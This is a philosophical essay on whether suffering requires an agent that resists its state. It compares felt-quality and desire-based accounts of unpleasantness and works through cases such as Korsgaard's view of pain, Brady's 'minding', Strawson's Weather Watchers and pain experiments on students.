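# Does suffering require an agent that resists or moves away from a state?

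## The claim and the meanings of "suffering", "agent" and "resists"

Philosophers disagree about what makes a state count as suffering, and part of the disagreement is about resistance. Some hold that a state is suffering only if whoever is in it wants it gone, fights it or tries to get away from it. Others hold that a state can feel bad in itself, and that wanting it gone is a response to the badness, not part of it. Researchers have written at length about pain and about particular emotions such as guilt and grief. But according to Bain, Brady and Corns (2020), in *Philosophy of suffering*, they have mostly neglected the general questions of what all these negative states have in common and when one of them amounts to suffering.

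A short exchange on LessWrong, an internet forum, shows the dispute in its simplest form. The post *does si disfavor computationalism* is mainly about whether conscious experience depends on the brain's computations or on some specific physical process in it. It also says in passing that desire seems inherent to pain and suffering, because "there has to be a thing that wants not-that". A commenter asked why this should be clear. He wrote that a toothache "just feels bad on its own", like a dissonance, and that when he pinches himself to cause pain, he wants the pain and it still hurts.

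The same commenter said that people who meditate a lot often lose their sense of agency, and a layer of suffering with it, but that a baseline experience remains. Another participant reported that once aversion has properly dropped away, pain changes so much that one would not recognise it as related to the pain felt before. These are a few people's reports about their own minds, and they do not obviously conflict, because the "baseline" could be a sensation, the badness of the sensation, or both.

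### Pain sensation, unpleasantness and suffering

The pain sensation consists of a pain's location, strength and quality (dull or sharp, for example). Unpleasantness, which philosophers and psychologists also call negative valence, is how bad an experience feels. Experiences other than pain can also be unpleasant, such as the smell of sour milk or the memory of a tactless remark. Defining suffering here would take sides in the dispute, but nearly everybody would agree that a person kept awake by an abscessed tooth is suffering. Most philosophers think suffering requires more than mild unpleasantness. Some think mild unpleasantness is enough, and a few think a person can suffer without experiencing anything bad.

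In medical usage, pain is unpleasant by definition. In 1979 the International Association for the Study of Pain defined it as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" linked to actual or potential tissue damage, and added that a pricking feeling that is not unpleasant should not be called pain (the definition is reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain*). The revised definition, quoted in *The importance of enworlded selfhood for understanding chronic pain-related suffering*, loosens the link to tissue damage but keeps the word "unpleasant". Taken strictly, this rules out a pain that bothers no one, which is awkward because people with the rare condition called pain asymbolia identify what they feel as pain but show no distress at it. Talking about the sensation and its unpleasantness separately leaves open whether pain must be unpleasant.

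People seem to use "suffering" for something that their ratings of pain's intensity and unpleasantness miss. Bustan, Gonzalez-Roldan and colleagues (2018), in *Psychological, cognitive factors and contextual influences in pain and pain-related suffering*, asked 24 healthy students to rate intensity, unpleasantness and suffering on separate scales, and deliberately left all three words undefined. In some sessions, plastic forceps pinched the web of skin between two fingers for two and a half or three and a half minutes. In others, a device fired small blunt projectiles at a finger. In the group's earlier studies, a statistical analysis that looks for independent patterns in the ratings had attributed most of the variation to intensity, but suffering came out as a third component, distinct from intensity and unpleasantness. Ratings of this kind cannot show whether what the other two ratings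 miss is an attitude or a further feeling.

### Subjects and agents

*Conceptualizing suffering and pain* stresses that suffering is "experienced by somebody". This implies a subject, a being that has the experience, but not necessarily an agent, a system that acts for itself. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what agency requires. The least demanding accounts require only a feedback loop or the ability to keep one's own body going, while stricter ones require desires or the capacity to reflect on them. The LessWrong writer requires only something that wants, which places the claim somewhere in the middle.

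A sense of agency, by contrast, is the feeling of being the one who acts. A person can lack it while desires still guide what they do, as when a driver on a familiar road changes gear without feeling that they decided to. The meditators who lose their sense of agency may therefore still have aversions. Their reports bear on whether suffering needs an agent only if they have lost their aversions too, and the other participant in the exchange had that case in mind.

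### Five readings of "resistance"

Suppose a cook takes hold of an iron pan that has just come out of the oven.

One meaning of "resists" is moving away, and its simplest form is a reflex, such as a hand jerking back from something hot. Nociceptors, nerve endings in the skin that respond to potentially harmful stimuli, send a signal to the spinal cord, where circuits contract the muscles that withdraw the limb. Heat nociceptors start firing at around 38 to 42°C, whereas proteins in the tissue begin to break down at about 45°C (Morrison, Perini and Dunham, 2013, *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior*), so the hand usually moves in response to a risk of damage. Withdrawal reflexes also occur in anaesthetised animals, which presumably feel nothing. More complicated movements build on the reflex. *How Accurate Appraisal of Behavioral Costs and Benefits Guides Adaptive Pain Coping*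 describes early experiments in which dogs that received electric shocks learned to jump a barrier into a safe compartment, and did so faster with each new exposure. A cook who burns a hand and reaches for an oven glove the next time has learned in a similar way.

If the pan has hot oil in it and a small child is standing beside the stove, the cook holds on for the two steps to the counter but feels a strong urge to let go the whole way. Resistance in this sense is an urge. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, for instance, holds that the painfulness of pain lies in our inclination to fight the sensation. A person can have the urge without moving, either because they hold the movement back, as the cook does, or because paralysis prevents it.

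Resistance can also be a desire, such as the cook's desire for the burning feeling to stop. This desire is about the experience, whereas the urge is to let go of the pan. An anaesthetic that instantly numbed the hand would satisfy the desire even while the pan went on burning the skin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong, an early defender of the view that feeling pain is a kind of perception, took the painfulness of pain to be its power to evoke a "peremptory desire" that the perception should cease. Michael Brady uses "minding" for an occurrent desire that an unpleasant experience not be occurring. "Occurrent" means that the desire is now at work in the mind, steering attention, thought or action. The cook's general wish never to get burnt is not occurrent, because the cook has it even when it isn't affecting any of these.

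Other philosophers think the opposition is part of the feeling itself. On their view, called imperativism, the burning contains a command. Richard Hall words it as "Stop! Stop doing what you're doing with this bodily part", and Manolo Martínez words it as an order to make sure the damage no longer exists. The cook with the hot oil receives the command and disobeys it. Unlike a desire, which is the cook's attitude to the burning, the command is part of the burning whatever the cook's attitude.

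We can also describe the whole event as correcting an error. A feedback control system compares what it senses with a reference value and acts to shrink the difference, which is the error. In the cook's case, the sensed value might be skin temperature and the reference value some safe limit, and the arm pulls back until the error is gone. A thermostat does the same for a room. Morrison and colleagues also write about error signals in pain, but they mean prediction error, the difference between the signal a group of neurons predicted and the signal that arrived. A cook who knows how hot the pan is and grips it anyway may have a large control error and a small prediction error.

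### How strong is the claim?

The claim that suffering involves resistance can be modest or ambitious. In its most modest form, it means that the two usually go together. Few people would deny this, and it allows exceptions.

There is some evidence for a stronger claim, that resistance causes suffering or makes it worse. *Pain and the Triple Network Model* suggests that in people who cope poorly, catastrophizing (a tendency to magnify the threat of a pain, dwell on it and feel helpless before it) could amplify both the pain's intensity and its unpleasantness. Among the students whom Bustan and colleagues tested, reports of suffering were associated mainly with fear of pain and with active coping strategies. Fearful students might suffer even when the pain was low, and students who coped actively might suffer less despite more pain. But these student findings are associations in a sample of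 24, and neither fear nor catastrophizing is quite the same as resistance. A person who feels helpless may well have stopped resisting. Someone who thinks that badness is simply a felt quality can also accept the causal claim, because resistance could cause or worsen suffering without being part of what suffering is.

Philosophers disagree about the constitutive claim that suffering consists partly in resistance. On this view, there is no suffering without resistance, however intense the sensation, roughly as there is no debt without a creditor. *Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports the claim with a thought experiment about an experience of suffering that has little or no effect on your attention and is easy to ignore. The writer would call this mild suffering at most, and perhaps not suffering at all, and concludes that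 our concept of suffering probably includes desire as well as unpleasantness. One might reply that the example is weak evidence, because it is hard to imagine an experience that is easy to ignore and still very unpleasant. The experience may seem like mild suffering only because we imagine it as less unpleasant.

Resistance could enter at two points. It could be what makes a sensation unpleasant, or it could be what turns an unpleasant experience into suffering. Brady thinks it does both. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Suffering and Virtue* quotes his definition, on which a subject suffers "when and only when" she has an unpleasant experience and an occurrent desire that this experience not be occurring. The unpleasant experience itself consists of a sensation and a desire that the sensation not be occurring. One could accept that suffering requires a desire that the experience not be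 occurring, but deny that unpleasantness requires a desire about the sensation. On that view, a toothache feels bad by itself, as the LessWrong commenter insists, but becomes suffering only when the person minds it.

The main reason for rejecting the first desire is that it seems natural to say people want a pain to stop because it is painful. If its painfulness just is their wanting it to stop, this appears to get the explanation backwards.

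Brady's phrase "when and only when" combines two claims. "Only when" means that each condition is necessary for suffering, and "when" means that the two conditions are jointly sufficient. The dispute over resistance is about necessity, so a single clear case of suffering without resistance would refute the claim that suffering requires resistance. Cases of resistance without suffering, such as the anaesthetised animal's reflex or the thermostat, count only against the view that resistance is sufficient.

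### Wanting the pain and resisting it

Whether pinching oneself is a counterexample to the constitutive claim depends on what counts as resistance. The person wants the pain, and it hurts. The fingers stay clamped, so there is no movement away, and the person's considered choice is in favour of the pain. But the person may still feel an urge to let go, or want the feeling to stop while also wanting to produce it, just as a patient can want an injection and want the needle out. An imperativist would say that the feeling commands the person to stop and that the person overrules it. If so, one part of the person resists what another part has chosen, and the case counts only against a theory on which the resistance must be the person's overall verdict.

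If a defender can always postulate some hidden opposition when something hurts, no case could ever count against the claim. The defender therefore needs evidence of the urge or desire other than the pain itself, for example that the grip weakens or that the person has to concentrate to hold the pinch.

A brief pinch is also a poor example of suffering, though a longer one can be a better example. The students in the forceps experiment had volunteered, were paid and could stop at any time, and four of the 34 dropped out. Those who stayed still gave ratings of suffering. One description that Bustan and colleagues drew from the interviews, mentioned by at least four participants, was "I do not want to experience what is happening to me". A person can evidently choose to undergo something without wanting to feel it.

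In *Why Self-Induced Pain Feels Less Painful than Externally Generated Pain* (Wang, Wang and Luo, 2011), volunteers held a ring wound with many-sided beads in the left hand. Either they squeezed that hand with their own right hand or the experimenter squeezed it. The volunteers rated the self-inflicted pain as less intense and less unpleasant, and brain scans showed reduced activity in regions associated with pain. This doesn't establish that pain hurts less when a person resists it less. The volunteers had presumably agreed to both procedures, and voluntary movement generally dampens sensation, so the difference may have nothing to do with what they wanted.

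### Which beings can suffer

The answer affects which beings we should think can suffer. If suffering requires a desire about one's own experience, then newborn babies and many animals can suffer only if they are capable of such desires, which some philosophers doubt. If it requires only an urge, the requirement is much easier to meet. If it requires only correcting an error, almost anything that regulates itself meets the requirement, and some other condition, most likely consciousness, has to explain why thermostats do not suffer.

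If felt badness needs no resistance, a being might suffer without wanting anything. *does si disfavor computationalism* notes that theories identifying experience with a physical phenomenon, such as activity in the brain's electromagnetic field, do not depend on there being anything that wants. It is also possible, at least in principle, for a being to have its desires frustrated and feel nothing. Mogensen (2024) argues in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* that if getting what one desires is good for one, then some individuals with no capacity for consciousness should count as welfare subjects, beings for whom things can go well or badly. Such an individual would not suffer on any account that makes suffering an experience, but it might on accounts that allow suffering without experience.

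## Felt badness as a quality of experience

A being could suffer without wanting anything only if an experience can be bad without any attitude toward it. Felt-quality theorists think it can. On their view, an experience is unpleasant because of how it feels, much as a sound is shrill because of how it sounds, and wanting it to stop is a reaction to that unpleasantness. In *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, Bramble (2011) contrasts this view with attitude theories, on which nausea is unpleasant only because the person dislikes it or wants it to end.

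Felt-quality theory is compatible with Brady's view that an unpleasant experience becomes suffering only when the person minds it. To conclude that suffering can occur without resistance, one has to add another claim, such as that suffering is simply unpleasantness above a certain strength.

### One feeling, or a dimension of all of them

On Bramble's version, an experience is unpleasant if and only if it contains a particular kind of feeling, "the unpleasant feeling". He knew of no one who had explicitly defended this in print, except possibly G. E. Moore. Bramble thinks the feeling must permeate an experience such as a toothache, in quantities too faint to notice one at a time, rather than occur alongside it as a separate sensation. If two people listen to the same Bach and only one of them enjoys it, the pleasant feeling runs through her experience of the music and is missing from his.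 Bramble suggests thinking of a stubbed toe to get some idea of the unpleasant feeling, because it produces a great deal of that feeling at once in one place.

The other version does not posit a special ingredient. Shelly Kagan, whom Bramble quotes, compares pleasure with loudness. A symphony, falling rain and a bird's chirping are very different sounds, and loudness is not an extra sound in each of them, but we can still rank them by how loud they are. Roger Crisp makes a similar comparison with colour. Seeing blue and seeing red are both experiences of colour, though nothing about blue is reddish, and enjoyable experiences can likewise differ in every detail and all feel good. If the same is true of unpleasant experiences, a burn and a bereavement might both be unpleasant in the way that a drum and a trumpet are both loud.

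Bramble rejects both comparisons. He says colour experiences share only that they are visual, whereas pleasant experiences can come from any of the senses or from none. He objects to the loudness comparison because you stop hearing a tune when its volume falls to nothing, but someone who gets bored sitting in the park can lose all the pleasure and still have the experience of sitting there. I think this second objection damages Kagan's example more than his idea, because some dimensions of an experience can fall to zero without ending it. If a colour photograph fades to grey, we still see the picture. If unpleasantness is more like the strength of a colour than like loudness, a burn could lose all its unpleasantness and remain as a burning sensation, which is roughly how people with pain asymbolia describe their pain.

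Kagan, Crisp and Bramble all write mainly about pleasure and expect pain to mirror it. Swenson (2006) warns in *Pain and Value* that moving claims freely between the two hides what is distinctive about pain.

### Reasons for placing the badness in the feeling

Stuart Rachels (1998) thinks that unpleasantness is intrinsic to an experience. He means that it depends only on what the experience is like in itself, so a perfect duplicate would be just as unpleasant whatever its owner's attitude. His first reason is introspection. When you twist your ankle or jam your finger, the hurting seems to be right there in the experience. He asks readers to check this against their own unpleasant experiences.

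Hare (1964) describes touching something that is getting hotter. At some point the warmth turns into pain, and when we call the sensation painful, we do not mean that the warmth is now so intense that we dislike it. This is a good reason to think that the pain sensation is something other than warmth plus dislike, but it doesn't settle whether the badness of the pain is distinct from our dislike of it.

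When we introspect, we may also find resistance inside the feeling. Swenson imagines someone trying to keep a hand in a pot of water as it slowly comes to the boil. Part of the pain, he says, is the feeling that the hand is rebelling and pulling itself out. He agrees that the badness lies in how the pain hurts, but he thinks this includes fear, the urge to flee and the loss of control over one's own attention. So introspection is fairly good evidence that badness is felt, but much weaker evidence that the feeling is free of aversion.

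Another argument for a felt quality is that desire theories get the explanation backwards, since we want a pain to stop because it is unpleasant. But even if desire theorists have no good answer to this, the argument supports evaluativism too. Evaluativists think an unpleasant pain is an experience of the body with evaluative content, and they can also say that the unpleasantness comes first and the desire second. *Why Take Painkillers?* (Bain, 2017), for example, argues from an evaluativist position that the unpleasantness of pain is bad in itself and not merely for its effects.

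Rachels also argues against the dislike view by asking why a sensation that is neutral in itself, combined with someone's dislike of it, should be awful. A defender of the view might answer that liking and disliking often make things important. Baseball cards, for instance, matter because people like having them. Rachels replies that his own worthless baseball card is good to have because it gives him pleasant experiences. This reply won't persuade anyone who thinks that getting what one wants matters in itself. Felt-quality theorists must also leave something unexplained. Bramble concedes that nothing explains why the pleasant feeling, rather than the smell of jasmine, makes an experience good, but he thinks no explanation is needed.

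### Unpleasantness that nobody notices

Bramble's main argument against attitude theories is that people can have experiences they don't notice. In an example he takes from Daniel Haybron, you have lived with a whining refrigerator for so long that you no longer hear it. When the compressor stops, the silence is glorious, and you realise that you have a headache and that the noise had been spoiling your experience all along. In another example, Eric Schwitzgebel's wife tells him that he seems angry about doing the dishes. He honestly looks for the anger, doesn't find it and denies it, but he thinks she is probably right.

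Bramble argues that if these experiences were unpleasant while the person was entirely unaware of them, no attitude made them unpleasant, because a person cannot want an experience to stop without some awareness of it. An attitude theorist could say that an experience is unpleasant if the person would want it to stop once fully aware of it. Bramble answers that becoming aware of an experience can change how unpleasant it is. Chris Heathwood and Fred Feldman, two leading attitude theorists, have since replied to his objection in different ways. In *Unknown pleasures*, Bramble (2020) concludes that neither reply succeeds.

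His examples can be described differently. Perhaps the silence was pleasant by contrast, and the noise had been causing a headache of which the person was dimly aware. His argument also addresses only attitudes to experiences, so it leaves out some kinds of resistance. An urge to get away from the noise is about the noise, not the experience of hearing it, and a man who bangs the plates about while denying that he is angry may have failed to notice an urge as well as his anger. The refrigerator example is therefore stronger against Brady, who requires a desire about one's own experience, than against someone who requires only an urge.

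### The heterogeneity objection

The best-known objection to felt-quality theory is that unpleasant experiences are too different from one another. Put in steps, it runs as follows:

1. If unpleasantness is a felt quality, then nausea, grief and a burn all feel alike in some respect.
2. If they felt alike in some respect, we could find the likeness by attending to them.
3. When we attend to them, we find no such likeness.
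4. So unpleasantness is not a felt quality.
5. Yet nausea, grief and burns do have something in common that makes us call them all unpleasant, and the best remaining candidate is our attitude to them.

Feldman makes the argument about pleasure by comparing the warm, drowsy feeling of sunbathing with the cold, invigorating feeling of drinking a beer on a hot day. Korsgaard gives a similar list for pain. Felt-quality theorists disagree about which step of the argument to reject.

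Bramble says we shouldn't expect to find the likeness. If the unpleasant feeling comes in tiny amounts, in different patterns in different experiences, we would fail to find it even if it were there. He adds that people make large mistakes about their current experience, as the husband at the sink does. This is consistent, but the less we can trust introspection about what our experiences have in common, the less we can trust it as evidence that the hurt is right there in the jammed finger.

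Kagan and Crisp would say that we do find a likeness among unpleasant experiences if we stop looking for a shared ingredient. People can often say whether a night of toothache was worse than a day of homesickness, which supports this view by suggesting a single scale of unpleasantness. But a desire theorist can explain the same comparison by saying that we rank the two by how strongly we wanted each to end.

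Rachels agrees with the objectors that unpleasant experiences are too varied to share a feel. He suggests that they might share a physical property that feels different depending on what else is going on in the brain, but admits that relying on this could be wishful thinking. He prefers to say that unpleasant experiences are just those that are bad because of how they feel, or those that one ought to dislike merely as feelings. Each is then bad in its own way. On the second formulation, one ought to dislike an unpleasant experience even if nobody does, so resistance is the fitting response to a bad experience, not part of it. The drawback is that "unpleasant" becomes an evaluative word, so anyone who doubts that experiences can be good or bad in themselves must also doubt that any are unpleasant.

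*An Honest Look at Hybrid Theories of Pleasure* defends a compromise on which pleasurable experiences are those that dispose us to desire them because of how they feel. The corresponding view of unpleasantness would be that grief and burns are both unpleasant because the way each feels disposes us to want it gone, even if they don't feel alike. We can be disposed to want something without actually wanting it, so on this view an experience could be unpleasant even when we have no desire about it.

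The lack of a common feel among unpleasant experiences doesn't show that they involve a common attitude either. Someone with a burnt hand wants the feeling to stop, while someone in grief wants the dead person back and may not want to stop grieving. If both count as "being against it", we can fairly ask what the two attitudes have in common. The lack of a common feel is evidence against a single recognisable sensation of badness, but I don't think it refutes a dimension of badness, and it gives attitude theories less of an advantage than their defenders suppose.

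### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality*, Galen Strawson imagines a race called the Weather Watchers, who live rooted to the ground and take a keen interest in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and emotions, but they lack the physiology for any kind of behaviour. Unlike a paralysed person, who would move if the paralysis lifted, they are not even disposed to behave.

Strawson has to grant the Weather Watchers desires because he uses their story to challenge the idea that to want something is to be disposed to act so as to get it. Neil Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story succeeds against this idea, and reports that Strawson connects wanting with pleasant and unpleasant experience instead. A Weather Watcher in a hailstorm may want both the hail and the stinging to stop, so the story may not show suffering without resistance.

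So how much resistance does the case remove?

- Movement away goes completely, and so does any tendency to move.
- An urge goes if an urge is a readiness of the body to act. A felt craving for the hail to end could remain, but that is hard to tell apart from a desire.
- Desire stays. It can even be occurrent in the sense Brady needs, because it can hold the creature's attention on the stinging.
- A command could stay as part of what the stinging conveys, although nobody could carry it out. Imperativists who think that a state is a command only if it tends to produce action would have to say that it goes.
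- Correction goes if it requires acting on the world or the body. Nothing in the story rules out the correction of errors within the creature's own thinking.

The Weather Watchers are therefore a counterexample to theories that tie suffering to behaviour or a disposition to behave, but not to theories that tie it to desire. The Weather Watchers could also be imagined without desires, so that they feel a sting but have no desire for it to stop. But the two sides already disagree about whether such a creature suffers, and a desire theorist will say that it has a sensation but does not suffer.

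Even the original story shows less than it seems to if we can conceive of things that are not possible. A person who knows no chemistry can conceive of water that is not H2O, although there could be no such water. This person is really imagining some other liquid that looks and tastes like water. Saul Kripke argued that no similar mistake can occur with pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. So if we can imagine the feeling of being stung, we are imagining the right feeling. But the story also requires the absence of any disposition to behave, and it is not clear that we can imagine an absence like that. When I picture a rooted creature sitting motionless in the hail, the same picture would fit a creature straining to get away.

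Strawson defines a mental being as one that is capable of experience, and says that in doing so he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument". By this definition, anything that feels the hail has a mind, whatever it cannot do. But the definition does not show that the Weather Watchers feel the hail, and someone who thinks that experience arises only in systems organised for action will deny that they do. The story makes it plausible that our concept of wanting does not include behaviour, but it leaves open whether any physical system could be a Weather Watcher.

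### If badness and aversion can come apart

The more sharply felt-quality theorists separate badness from aversion, the stranger it is that the two so reliably occur together. J. N. Findlay objected that if unpleasantness were just another quality of experience, like loudness, it would be "a gross, empirical accident" that we avoid it.

Rachels works out how large an accident it would be that humans respond to pleasant and unpleasant experiences as they do. Creatures might generally avoid unpleasant experiences, pursue them, or show no pattern, and they might generally dislike them, like them, or show no pattern. The same options exist for pleasant experiences, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible psychologies, and ours looks like the only rational one. Natural selection does not explain our luck, because it would favour creatures that sought out terrible feelings if eating and mating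 felt terrible.

He offers two possible replies. We might refuse to assign probabilities to whole possible worlds, and then we would have no basis for calling our psychology improbable. Or, for all we know, the universe could contain a great many sentient species spread evenly over the 81 psychologies, and ours is one of the fortunate ones. The second reply makes a very large assumption about the universe to defend a theory of pain.

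Bramble prefers Irwin Goldstein's answer that we are averse to pain because we recognise that it is bad. On this view, creatures indifferent to their pain either fail to recognise that it is bad or recognise this and fail to care. Bramble responds to the worry that this credits a cat with judgements about value by suggesting that even a cat may have some elementary sense that its pain is bad.

A desire theorist needs none of this, because on that view an unpleasant experience that nobody is against is impossible. I think this is the biggest advantage resistance accounts have over felt-quality theory, but not every attitude theory has the full advantage. Rachels points out that if unpleasantness consists in being disliked, and disliking something is distinct from acting against it, nine combinations of behaviour towards the pleasant and the unpleasant are still possible.

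### Passivity, and being unable to side with one's own suffering

Emmanuel Levinas, in "Useless Suffering" (1982), describes suffering as pure undergoing, the opposite of something a person does. He grants that it is present in consciousness as a content, as a colour or a sound is, but he thinks consciousness cannot take it in, make sense of it or make it its own, as it can with a colour. He thinks suffering is more passive than the senses, because seeing and hearing already involve an active kind of reception.

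This fits badly with any account on which suffering is a kind of fighting, but suffering may still involve opposition. A person overwhelmed by pain may do nothing about it and still desperately want it to end. Levinas himself describes a refusal within suffering, a kind of revulsion. On his description, the rejection is part of the feeling's content, not a later response to it. That is closer to Swenson's rebellious hand than to a plain quality like loudness. Levinas describes this refusal but doesn't argue for it, so his account will mainly persuade readers who recognise their own suffering in it.

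A recent argument in moral philosophy goes in the opposite direction. Its conclusion is that if we take any attitude to our own suffering for its own sake, we can only be against it. "Suffering" here means a whole experience, including any pleasant parts, with a definite overall degree of emotional aversiveness. To value something for its own sake, we must be disposed to feel positively about it when we have it fully in view, which for suffering means while we are undergoing it and attending to how it feels. But a positive feeling would make the experience less aversive overall, so we would be valuing a milder experience than the one we started with. Being neutral supposedly also makes the experience milder, though this is harder to see, since adding nothing good to a bad experience would seem to leave it as bad as before.

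People who are used to giving blood look like a counterexample. *Passé Pains* quotes Bradford, who describes minor, familiar pains as experiences that we recognise as unpleasant but accept. The argument allows for this, because it concerns the whole experience, and a person can accept or even value one bad component of it. But then that component seems to be unpleasant even though the person isn't against it, which felt-quality theorists say is possible.

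Felt-quality theorists can accept the argument's conclusion too. Perhaps the only attitude we can take to our suffering is a negative one, although suffering does not consist in that attitude and we might take none. Similarly, every step from the North Pole is a step south, but being at the pole does not consist in walking south, and a person can stand still there. The conclusion would even give these theorists part of an answer to Findlay. It would rule out creatures that favour their own suffering, so they would only have to account for creatures with no attitude to it.

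One step in the argument could be a problem for felt-quality theorists. Being against our suffering might make it more aversive, which would change the experience, so we could not be against that exact experience. The reply is that suffering already includes an aversion to itself, and our being against it simply adopts that aversion. Felt-quality theorists can accept this if the built-in aversion is a way of feeling, but if it is an attitude, then resistance was part of the suffering from the start.

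## Resistance as an urge or a desire that the feeling stop

If the aversion in suffering is an attitude, it may be what makes the experience bad. Korsgaard (1992) defends a view of this kind about pain in *The Sources of Normativity*. She holds that the painfulness of pain consists in the fact that its sensations are ones "we are inclined to fight". She agrees that these sensations have a certain character, but denies that the painfulness consists entirely in that character.

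According to Korsgaard, biology has in some cases wired us to fight sensations that are not horrible in themselves, because pain could not protect us otherwise. She also thinks the rival view, that being in pain is a matter of having a horrible sensation, explains less than it seems to. On that view, a person in pain would apparently be contemplating the sensation, and Korsgaard wonders what would be so horrible about that.

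### Does relaxing leave the sensation unchanged?

Korsgaard observes that pain becomes less horrible when people take a tranquilliser or lie down. According to her, the sensations do not change, so the relief must come from a weaker inclination to fight them. She says that pain wouldn't hurt if you could relax and enjoy it.

The sensations probably don't stay the same. Lying down takes the load off a bad back, and someone with a migraine usually lies down in a dark, quiet room. Some tranquillisers also relax the muscles, so a cramp may ease. A felt-quality theorist can easily explain the relief in such cases, because the sensation itself has probably weakened.

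Swenson, in *Pain's Evils*, quotes Korsgaard's remark to support his assumption that the same painful sensation can occur with different reactions. He also uses Hare's example of a man who dives into cold water repeatedly until he stops minding the cold. But Hare simply stipulates that the water feels just as cold as before, and says that a change in the feeling would spoil the example. Swenson gives a better example of his own. Kylie, a weightlifter, hates the burning in her muscles as she helps carry a friend's couch upstairs. Partway up, she realises that moving furniture is weightlifting too, and she comes to like the burn. Her realisation doesn't clear the lactic acid from her muscles, so it is more plausible in her case that the sensation stays the same. Swenson also cites experiments, some of them using hypnosis, to support the claim that a painful sensation can vary independently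 of the accompanying emotions and attitudes.

So a sensation can probably stay the same while the reaction changes, even if lying down is a poor illustration of it. But this shows only that a pain's painfulness is distinct from its burning or stabbing character. Felt-quality theorists can accept that by treating unpleasantness as a further feature of how the experience feels. They can also reverse Korsgaard's explanation and say that relaxing makes the pain less unpleasant, which leaves the person with less to fight. Or the relief may come from a reduction in fear. Swenson describes a patient who must have an operation without anaesthetic and knows that the pain will get worse after the first incision. The fear makes the present pain much worse, and a tranquilliser would presumably help by reducing that fear. The best test would be to study people who choose to stop fighting a pain while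 its cause stays the same, and experienced meditators are the closest we have to such people.

Kylie's case is also difficult for Korsgaard. Kylie looks forward to the burn she gets in the gym and enjoys how it feels, though she admits that it hurts. Swenson imagines that Kylie takes a drug that suppresses the burn without affecting her lifting, and that afterward she says she enjoyed the workout less and wouldn't take the drug again. If hurting consists in our inclination to fight a sensation, a sensation that Kylie welcomes should not hurt. Korsgaard could reply that Kylie's body resists the burn even though she welcomes it. That is plausible for the last seconds of a heavy set, but less plausible for another of Swenson's characters, who likes her coffee just hot enough to burn her lips.

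### What different pains share, and what animals reject

Korsgaard then asks why we count things as different as nausea, cramps and pinpricks as pains. She answers that we are inclined to fight all of them, and so turns the heterogeneity objection into support for a positive account. She extends this answer to grief, rage and disappointment, which she says involve an overwhelming urge to fight the world instead of our sensations.

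The extension leaves cases of suffering with rather little in common, since wanting to fight a sensation is different from wanting to fight the world. Some suffering also seems to involve little urge to fight anything. *The World According to Suffering* (Kauppinen 2019) quotes the writer Andrew Solomon, who describes feeling himself "sagging under what was much stronger than I" during a major depression. Solomon may have wanted the depression to end, but the feeling he describes is not much like an urge to fight.

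Her last argument follows Aristotle in describing a living thing as one whose organisation serves to keep it in existence. An animal does this partly by perceiving threats and revolting against them. When it needs food, for example, it feels hungry, and the pain is its revolt against the threat it perceives in being hungry, not the sensation of hunger itself. She calls pain "the unreflective rejection of a threat to your identity", and compares it to obligation, in which a person reflects on a way of acting and rejects it as incompatible with who she is.

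Korsgaard's account explains well why animals should have something like pain, but it explains less well what hurting is. Carbon monoxide threatens an animal that feels nothing wrong, and nerve damage can make a healthy foot hurt. Korsgaard might answer that the animal rejects only the threats it perceives, and that it can perceive one that isn't there. But rejection can also happen without feeling, as when an anaesthetised animal withdraws its limb by reflex. She therefore has to add that the animal is conscious of what it rejects, and we can still ask why conscious rejection should hurt.

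Her description of the animal also contains some tension. She writes that it finds its hunger unpleasant and "is moved to get something to eat". If finding it unpleasant comes before the movement, the badness comes before the resistance. She also calls pain the perception of a reason to change one's condition, which is different from an urge. A tired night watchman can perceive a reason to investigate a noise and feel no inclination to get up. This part of her view fits evaluativism at least as well as it fits the claim that pain consists in fighting.

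### From an urge to a desire

In *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, Kelley summarises Chris Heathwood's theory as the view that a sensory pain is a sensation that one is averse to experiencing. The theory does not require the subject to fight the sensation. Bain attributes to Heathwood, Armstrong and Brady the view that a pain is unpleasant because its subject has an intrinsic desire that it not occur.

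"Intrinsic" means that the person wants this for its own sake. A woman hiding behind a curtain may want a tickle in her nose to go away only because a sneeze would reveal her, and that desire doesn't make the tickle unpleasant. The desire also has to be about the present. Bain points out that if at noon you want a pain to stop immediately, and it stops a millisecond later, you arguably got what you wanted. But the pain was still unpleasant at noon, so the desire has to be that the pain not be occurring now, which no later relief can satisfy.

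This theory accounts for people who are too exhausted to fight better than Korsgaard's does. It can also account for people who choose their pain, because "want" has two senses. Kauppinen takes the distinction from Heathwood, who notes that someone planning an evening with a partner can sensibly say that they don't want to do what they want to do, but what the partner wants to do. Wanting something in the functional sense means being disposed to bring it about, while wanting it in the felt sense means finding it attractive. A dental patient who keeps his mouth open wants the drilling to continue in the functional sense, even though he is thoroughly averse to how it feels.

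But a felt aversion may itself be intrinsically unpleasant. Kauppinen thinks this is true of a felt aversion to one's situation. If it is also true of an aversion to a sensation, then a desire theorist who explains the unpleasantness of the drilling by a felt aversion has explained one unpleasant thing by another. The theorist can avoid this by holding that the aversion doesn't need a feeling of its own, but then it is harder to say how we know the aversion is there.

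### One itch on two levels

Brady accepts this kind of theory of unpleasantness and explains suffering by adding a second desire. Here, "dislike" means the first desire, that a sensation not be occurring, and "minding" means the second, in Brady's sense.

- A sensation together with dislike of it is an unpleasant experience.
- An unpleasant experience together with minding it is suffering.

Brady (2021), in *Response to Commentators on Suffering and Virtue*, discusses a case from Christian Miller. Miller has the tiniest of itches on his leg, barely notices it and gives it a quick scratch. It would be absurd to say that he is suffering until he scratches. Brady replies that Miller's dislike of the itching may be enough to make him scratch, so although the itch is unpleasant, he need not mind the unpleasant experience.

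Suppose someone has the same itch under a plaster cast at three in the morning. The sensation may be no stronger, and they dislike it as Miller did. But they cannot reach it, can think of nothing else, and want the unpleasant experience to be over. On Brady's view, they have begun to suffer. If the itching stops, there is nothing left to dislike and the suffering ends. If an old friend rings and they talk for an hour, they may stop minding the itch even though it stays mildly unpleasant in the background. If they stopped disliking the sensation, they would still feel the itch, but it would not be unpleasant.

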